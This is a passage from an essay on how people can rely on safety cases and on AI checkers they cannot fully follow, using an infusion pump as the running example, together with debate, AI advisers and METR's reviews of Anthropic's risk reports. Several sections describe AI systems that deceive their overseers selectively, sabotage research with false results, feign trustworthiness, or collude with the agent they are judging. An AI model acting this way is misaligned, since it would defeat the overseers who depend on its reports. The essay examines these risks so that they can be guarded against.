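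A separate program could improve the check by listing the components mentioned in the design drawings, purchasing records and instructions for nurses, then comparing that list with the engineers' list. This would apply Fox and colleagues' method to the description of the system before the hazard analysis begins. The program might find the clamp, which appears in the nurses' instructions, but it would miss that nurses on one ward have started using tubing from another supplier unless a record mentioned it.

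A hospital cannot learn from published scores on clinical notes or code how many hazards such tools would miss in a pump. To measure that, researchers could remove known hazards from complete pump safety cases and give the checkers the same drawings and incident reports that an engineer would have. The removed hazards should include some that appear in those documents and some that a reviewer can only infer from how the pump works. A checker that found only the first kind would be useful for searching documents but a poor substitute for an engineer.

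### What two models may both have missed

The overlap between two lists of doubts can be used to estimate how many doubts are missing from both, as it was for the two teams' lists of hazards. Bloomfield tried this in 2025 with two language models.

Suppose one model raises 24 doubts about the pump and another raises 25, with 15 on both lists. The first model found 15 of the second model's 25 doubts, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the doubts that exist, its 24 doubts imply a total of 40:

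estimated total = 24 × 25 / 15 = 40

Together the models have found 34 different doubts (24 + 25 − 15), so about six remain. Without this estimate, a reviewer who sees 34 doubts might assume that two thorough searches had found everything.

As with the two teams, the estimate is too low if both lists miss the same doubts, which may well happen when two models are trained on similar text. Suppose there are really 60 doubts, 20 of which depend on how nurses behave on a night shift, and neither model has any information about that. The models could still produce exactly the same lists.

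| | No shared blind spot | 20 doubts that neither model can find |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts that exist | 40 | 60 |
| Found by the first model | 24 | 24 |
| Found by the second model | 25 | 25 |
| Found by both | 15 | 15 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 40 |
| Doubts still missing | 6 | 26 |

Nothing in the lists distinguishes the two situations.

The estimate can also be too low when every doubt has some chance of being found. Suppose there are 50 doubts, and each of two models has a 90% chance of finding each of 25 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 25 hard ones. On average, each model finds 25 doubts, and about 20 or 21 appear on both lists. The estimated total is about 30 instead of 50, because both models find most of the easy doubts and miss most of the hard ones.

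Fox and colleagues' results show the same problem with real data. Their two methods flagged notes with omissions from 77 and 59 consultations, including 52 that both methods flagged. From this overlap, the formula estimates that about 87 consultations had an omission, about three more than the 84 the methods found between them. But the comparison covered 112 consultations, and the team had planted the omissions. If all 112 had at least one, the methods missed 28. Both methods listed facts and checked for them, and both were poor at noticing when a fact was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere.

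Asking one model repeatedly is unlikely to solve this. Chen and colleagues had models answer the same listing question ten times, with settings that encouraged varied answers, and the ten lists combined still contained at most 55% of the correct items on average. The pump's reviewers would do better to vary the information as well as the model. One model could search the design drawings while another searched ward incident reports, though both would still miss anything that neither set of documents revealed.

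False doubts have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate. Suppose four of the first model's 24 doubts and five of the second model's 25 are mistaken, and none of the mistakes appears on both lists. Each model has then found 20 real doubts. Removing the mistakes lowers the estimated total from 40 to about 27, and the number still missing from six to about two. Models that suggest additions to everything they review could therefore make a nearly complete safety case appear to have many undiscovered problems.

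Even counting the overlap takes judgement, and the estimate depends on that count. One model might write that "the alarm may be late" and the other that "pressure builds slowly at low flow rates". An engineer would recognise these as the same doubt about the pump, but a program that compared the wording might count two. If the true overlap were 20 instead of 15, the estimated total would be 30, with only one doubt still missing. If it were 12, the total would be 50, with 13 missing.

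## Relying on a person or an AI system whose work one cannot follow

Hospital board members cannot repeat 300 clamp trials or judge how well a language model searches for hazards, so they have to rely on people and programs that can. If the understanding requirement forbade this, no board could approve anything complicated. Several recent proposals therefore offer criteria for when such reliance is acceptable.

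### Deferring on part of a case

Barrett and colleagues defend the understanding requirement but let a decision-maker meet it in one of two ways for each part of a safety case. With "direct grasp", the decision-maker can reconstruct, explain and defend the part personally. With "warranted deference", the decision-maker cannot reconstruct the part but knows what it contributes and can defend trusting the people who produced it. A chief executive could begin to defend that trust by writing that a second laboratory repeated 30 of the tests and got the same results, but not by writing only that "the laboratory tested this".

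The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they do not understand. For each entry, they record how well they understand it (not at all, its role only, partially or fully) and whether their decision depends on understanding it. A hospital's chief executive might write these two entries about the infusion pump.

| Entry | Do I grasp this? | Does my decision depend on it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
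| How the bubble sensor tells air from fluid | Its role only | No, only on the test results | Record the gap and carry on |
| Why the manufacturer thinks the twelve hazards are all the hazards | Its role only | Yes | Learn the reason, defer on good grounds, or do not approve |

The chief executive can leave the bubble sensor to the engineers, because the approval depends on whether the pump stops when there is air in the line, and the bench trials show that it does. The entry about the twelve hazards is different, because the chief executive knows that the safety argument fails if a hazard is missing, but not how the manufacturer searched for hazards. The chief executive might have good grounds for deferring if the hospital's own nurses and engineers had made a separate list and found nothing new. For this pump, a nurse might well have listed free flow, and the chief executive would have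 had to withhold approval.

The weak point is that people have to judge whether a gap matters without understanding what is in it. Suppose the bubble sensor works by shining a light through the tubing, and the manufacturer tested it only with clear fluids. A ward that gives cloudy nutritional fluids depends on how the sensor works, but a chief executive who has never heard about the light would answer "no" if asked whether it does. In the RobotCorp trial, one team member wrote that only the results of Gemini 2.5's internal architecture mattered to the decision, then added "IIUC", short for "if I understand correctly". It would be sensible to have an engineer check every "no".

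The trial also shows that such a register can leave a lot unsettled. The team made ten entries about the safety justification, the system and the decision. The decision depended on seven of them, and for six of those the team had not yet chosen whether to fill the gap, defer, or decline to decide.

The seventh concerned the many ways a coding agent might misbehave, which nobody could list in full. The team deferred to an argument that other controls would limit how much harm the agent could do, whatever it did. Such an argument is useful because it does not need a complete list of hazards. Similarly, a valve that physically limits the flow of a drug into a patient would protect against several causes of overdose, including some that nobody had thought of.

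### Six conditions for partial understanding

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra 2026), a paper on software security, starts from the premise that nobody fully understands a large system. Dykstra argues that organisations can choose only whether anyone is accountable for the limits of their understanding, and sets six conditions for that accountability. The table applies these conditions to the pump.

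| Condition | What it might mean for the pump |
|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | The approval names the patients, drugs and flow rates it covers, and states that nurses close the clamp before removing the tubing |
| Inspectable evidence | The hospital can examine the trial records themselves, and not only a program's summary of them |
| Assigned responsibility | A named engineer accepts the test evidence, and a named pharmacist keeps the list of drug strengths up to date |
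| Visible residual unknowns | The safety case records that nobody has tested the alarm at one millilitre an hour, and who must deal with this |
| Actionability | A ward sister knows when to take a pump out of use and has the authority to do it |
| Maintenance over time | A change of tubing supplier reopens every claim that relied on the old tubing |

The condition on evidence is compatible with the reliable-checking view if the hospital can inspect the checker's record for itself. The two seem to conflict because Dykstra holds that an AI system can help to produce and organise evidence, but that its assertion that something is safe is not enough. If a checker has been right in 990 of its last 1,000 cases, however, its next verdict is clearly worth something, and a hospital that can inspect that record has evidence for the verdict beyond the checker's assertion.

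The condition on action implies that different people need to understand different things. According to Dykstra, an operator should know what the system is doing now and how to intervene, an auditor should know who accepted the remaining uncertainty, and a patient should know how to challenge a decision. A single explanation would probably not serve any of them well.

Dykstra also proposes two ways to test whether an organisation meets the conditions. One is to pick an action and check whether each claim behind it leads back to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. The other is to measure "invalidation latency", the time an organisation takes to notice that a change has undermined something it relied on. A hospital could stage a drill in which the pharmacy announces a switch to a more concentrated drug, then time how long it takes somebody to ask about slow infusions. If that takes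 40 days, a real switch could leave the hospital using pumps for that long under an approval that no longer applies.

A safety case could meet all six conditions and still omit free flow, because people can record only the unknowns they have noticed. Dykstra accepts this and claims only that organisations that name what they do not know have fewer unguarded gaps and respond faster to surprises.

### Reviewing theories and leaving the assembly to tools

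Bloomfield suggests another way to reduce what people have to follow, in which reviewers study the general theories behind a safety argument and software assembles the argument from them. A theory here is a reusable piece of reasoning about a type of system, such as "a hazard is under control if the pump detects it, stops and sounds an alarm". Bloomfield and others built such a tool, which uses logical rules to assemble a case and attach the relevant evidence and defeaters. The reviewer still has to judge whether each theory is valid, whether it applies to this system, and whether the tool is trustworthy, but Bloomfield considers the rest routine.

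Whether a theory saves time depends on how often people can reuse it. Suppose a reviewer needs five hours to examine each argument from scratch, or 30 hours to examine a theory and then one hour for each use of it. The theory saves time from the eighth use onwards. If the theory is so hard that examining it takes 200 hours, it saves time only from the 51st use.

Bloomfield himself raises the objection that judging a theory may take as much understanding as reviewing the whole case, a problem he calls "theory opacity". He also mentions "theory scarcity", the lack of suitable theories to reuse in many fields. Review meetings may also produce fewer unexpected insights if reviewers start from a finished argument. Bloomfield presents the benefits as hypotheses and has not yet shown that reviewers who work this way find more problems.

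Concentrating the work on theories also makes a mistake more serious. The theory about alarms doesn't specify how soon an alarm must sound. If a reviewer misses this, the same gap will enter the argument for every hazard that relies on an alarm, and the safety case of every pump that uses the theory. Correcting the theory would fix them all at once. This is a reason to have a few people examine each theory very carefully, but they need to know about hospital wards as well as logic.

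### How much of the understanding requirement survives

All three proposals let people rely on work they have not followed if they have good grounds for trusting it. The reliable-checking view already demands such grounds, because it requires a process known to be reliable. The defenders of understanding may therefore seem to have accepted that view.

Barrett and colleagues set no limit on how much a decision-maker may defer, so a chief executive could defer on everything. Suppose the executive's statement describes in a sentence what each part of the pump's safety case is for, then cites the excellent record of the program that accepted the case. If this statement meets the understanding requirement, the requirement adds only paperwork to the reliable-checking view.

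Their own example suggests that it should not be good enough. In it, a reviewer has to defer on one evaluation but can explain the rest of the argument and predict what would follow if that evaluation were wrong. Similarly, a chief executive who knows how the bubble sensor fits into the case can say that if the sensor's trials prove worthless, patients are at risk from air in the line, but the protection against blocked lines is unaffected. The hospital can then keep using the pumps with an extra check by nurses, or withdraw them from the patients most at risk. Someone who was told only "accept" has to keep or reject the whole verdict.

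These positions accept that reliable checking is enough for the parts of a case, but they still require an understanding of how the parts fit together. This compromise works when a decision-maker trusts a laboratory about tests, a pharmacist about drugs and an engineer about alarms, because a failure by one does not undermine the others' work. It works much less well if a single AI system has checked every part.

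### Delegating to people and to software

People have always relied on colleagues and contractors. Dykstra gives four reasons to think that relying on software is different.

- **Responsibility.** A hospital can question an engineer who signs off a safety case, and a court or professional body can punish a negligent one. A program's approval makes nobody responsible unless people arrange for it to.
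- **Pace.** Meetings, signatures and audits evolved to keep up with human work. Software can produce far more than they can handle.
- **Outside influence.** Anyone who can affect what an AI system reads may be able to steer its conclusions. People can be deceived too, but organisations already treat that as an attack and train their staff to resist it.
- **Signs of doubt.** People hesitate, say that they don't know, or ask a colleague. AI systems write with much the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds, and their stated confidence is a poor guide to their reliability.

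Outside influence matters particularly for a checker of safety cases, because the company that wants approval writes the text that the checker reads.

Dykstra does not claim that delegating to people is safe. QinetiQ was accountable for its advice on the Nimrod but still did not read the reports.

Institutions could also reduce some of the differences. A contract can make the checker's supplier liable for bad verdicts, and a hospital can refuse to accept verdicts faster than its staff can sample them. The hospital can also compare the checker's stated confidence with its record. If the checker was right in 140 of the 200 cases where it reported 90% confidence, staff should read its "90%" as about 70%.

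This correction assumes that the checker treats real cases as it treated the 200 test cases. That assumption is usually fair for a careless reviewer, whose mistakes are unintentional. It is much less safe for an AI system that might have its own goals, because such a system could be accurate on most cases and misleading on the few that affect those goals.

### Deferring to AI advisers

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, helped to set out how developers might nevertheless rely on AI systems to judge other AI systems. They sort arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four kinds. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe, controls may prevent it from doing so, it may be able to but reliably behave well, or credible AI advisers may vouch for it. They expected developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order as AI systems became too complex for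 people to assess. The argument for relying on advisers runs:

1. AI advisers judge that a system is acceptably safe.
2. The advisers are at least as capable of judging this as the human decision-makers.
3. The advisers are trustworthy, meaning that they consistently give judgements of that quality when they are capable of it.
4. So the decision-makers can rely on the advisers' judgement.

Clymer and colleagues compare this to the way regulators rely on human experts. They think the premise about capability should be easy to verify by watching the advisers work. But matching people is a low standard for tasks that people do badly. The physicians who checked AI-drafted replies caught only a third of the errors on average, so an adviser that caught 40% would be more capable than they were but still miss most errors.

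Trustworthiness is harder to establish. One approach is to consult several advisers, argue that they would all be wrong in the same way only if they were pretending to be trustworthy, and then rule out pretence. Shared blind spots weaken this argument, so Clymer and colleagues suggest training the advisers on different data. Another approach is to work out what an adviser "believes" from its internal workings and compare that with what it says. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, no experiment had definitively located a model's beliefs.

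With both approaches, people can test advisers only on questions whose answers they can check, but they most need advice on questions whose answers they can't. Clymer and colleagues give the example of asking an adviser whether thousands of pages of research show that an AI system is safe. They propose proceeding in small steps, with each trusted system helping people develop a slightly stronger one. But if each step has a 99% chance of preserving trustworthiness, the chance that all 20 steps in a sequence do so is only about 82%. People would also need some way to notice when a step had failed, because every later adviser would depend on it.

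For now, Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against each system, with at least as much expert effort as went into the safety case, so that the decision-maker hears both sides as in a trial. This helps when the safety case omits a hazard, because a chief executive who would never have thought of free flow may still be able to judge an argument about it once someone raises it.

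### Debate as a source of assurance

Buhl and colleagues also propose a kind of trial, but with AI systems arguing both sides. Two systems debate the answer to a question, a judge decides which is right, and training rewards them accordingly. In the version they prefer, one system supports its answer with smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The systems keep dividing a disputed claim until they reach a question that a person can settle, so the judge never has to follow the whole argument. Buhl and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about moves that neither made, because both players anticipated where those moves would lead.

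Their sketch of a safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The danger is that it might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to establish four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
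2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Training continues while the agent is in use, which keeps that fraction small.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few wrong answers.

These claims depend on three main assumptions.

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it | State of the research in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has tried the strategies that training would reward most | It may look fully trained when it has held back its best arguments | No robust way to show this, though several early ideas |
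| A debater cannot win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find | Winning a debate is no longer a sign of being right | A new form of debate may solve this, provided small changes in the estimates do not change the answer |
| Human judgements on the final questions are reliable enough | Training rewards answers that exploit the judges' mistakes | Probably one of the hardest parts, according to Buhl and colleagues |

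The last assumption requires more of people than it may seem to, because judges' random errors should average out over many debates, but errors they share will not. Buhl and colleagues propose debating each finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. If judges accepted a false paper 20% of the time at random, five debates would all pass it only about 0.03% of the time. But if a shared bias led them to accept the same 20% of false papers every time, five debates would be no better than one.

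People also have to check that words keep the same meaning throughout. Suppose one branch of a debate about the pump ends with the claim "taking out the tubing stops the pump", and another with "a stopped pump delivers no drug". A judge who saw only the first claim would accept it because the motor stops, and a judge who saw only the second would accept it because they would picture a pump with its tubing in place. Together, the claims wrongly imply that taking out the tubing stops the drug, which overlooks free flow. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred form of debate does not prevent this, and hope that a later version will let debaters cross-examine each other about such inconsistencies. Until then, somebody has to read the definitions, as with a computer-checked proof.

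People must still make two further judgements because debate is meant to answer only certain kinds of question. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements, so a debate could estimate how often the pump's alarm will be late but not decide whether that is acceptable. They also limit the argument to settings where a few mistakes do little damage. A laboratory that asks 1,000 research questions can probably survive ten wrong answers, but a hospital that asks once whether a pump is safe may discover that the answer was wrong only when patients die. The third claim in the sketch fails there because retraining the system after a mistake comes too late. Buhl and colleagues offer some early ideas for extending the argument to high-stakes decisions.

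Earlier experiments that Buhl and colleagues review give debate some support. Debate helped judges reach the right answer when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when both knew much the same. A review of the pump might resemble the favourable experiments, since the debaters could have the design drawings. Debate would give an AI system a reason to mention a missing hazard, but the system would still have to know about it. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety case using debate, and they left parts of their own diagram without evidence.

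### Who checks the checker

Whichever method a developer uses, somebody has to show that the resulting checker is competent and honest. This requires a safety case for the checker, consisting of claims, evidence and an argument connecting them. If a second AI system assesses that case, that system needs its own safety case.

The problem already arises in the debate sketch. People cannot judge every debate, so models trained to imitate them would do most of the judging. Those models might misrepresent what people would have said, perhaps colluding with the agent they are judging. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judging models are capable of such deception, but are not sure an argument based on these tests would work for very capable models.

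Chains of people who each rely on the next person's work have the same structure. In a long enough chain, everyone may have good reasons to trust the next person while nobody at the end has looked at the evidence. Barrett and colleagues offer a test in which a decision-maker who accepted a risk on a technical team's word imagines learning that the team never understood the risk, then says how this would affect the decision.

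The regress does no harm if each safety case is easier to assess than the one before it. Lean meets this condition because people can examine its small core program once and then trust it to check proofs of any length. It also helps to spread the work of examining a checker over many safety cases. If experts spent five working years examining a checker that went on to review 10,000 cases, that would come to less than an hour per case. But a safety case for a general-purpose AI system is likely to be longer and more uncertain than one for an infusion pump, so a hospital that relied on such a system to assess its pumps might find the system's safety case harder to assess than the pumps' own.

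People can shorten the chain by using evidence that doesn't depend on the checker's honesty, such as tests with planted omissions or results from the wards, but gathering that evidence also takes some understanding.

### Two reviews of one AI company's risk report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks from its own systems. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight main claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models is low. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, which is the counterpart of "these twelve are all the hazards". Because Anthropic wrote that premise down, reviewers can challenge it.

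METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

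The reason for that verdict matters as much as the verdict. Someone who heard only that METR agreed would not know that METR might stop agreeing as the models became more capable. Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A decision-maker who understood why METR had agreed in October would see that the estimate was a reason to ask again.

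The two documents also show that a review based on more access can be harder for the public to check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, so the public can read all of it. For the November assessment, METR saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public therefore has to take much of that deeper assessment on trust.

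Missing evidence can also mislead readers in a particular direction. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this by studying the report more closely.

METR gives readers some grounds for trust. It discloses when Anthropic has redacted something that mattered to its conclusions, and describes the missing evidence as far as it can. It has also disagreed with the company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible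 that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Disagreeing does not prove that a reviewer is accurate, but readers would learn very little from a reviewer who always agreed.

Anthropic also asked one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to review a draft of the August report, which assessed the risks of that model and others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes and began its review by disclosing that it was a Claude model assessing Anthropic's work.

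Claude therefore had much more information than METR's reviewers had in October, but much less independence. Anthropic chose a good question, because comparing a draft with a company's own records is a promising way to find omitted facts. But the comparison would not reveal a danger that nobody at the company had recorded. The disclosure is also less useful than it would be from a person, because a human reviewer who declares a conflict of interest usually steps aside or lets somebody else check the work, whereas a model can produce the same sentence whether or not its review is fair.

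Language models that act as judges also tend to favour their own output, though this may not carry over to safety cases. A hospital could test this by giving its checker pairs of safety cases for the same pump. Each pair would contain a sound case written by an engineer and a case written by the checker itself that is missing a hazard. The hospital would then count how often the checker preferred its own.

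Dykstra proposes separating the evidence from any system that benefits from it, with more separation when more is at stake. An AI system that proposes a change should not also write the tests, keep the logs or set the rules for approval, and an independent reviewer should try to prove it wrong. Two models with the same instructions, data and incentives would not count as independent. For the pump, the manufacturer's model could draft the safety case and another company's model could check it for omissions. The hospital's nurses and engineers could choose which tests to run on the ward and watch the results.
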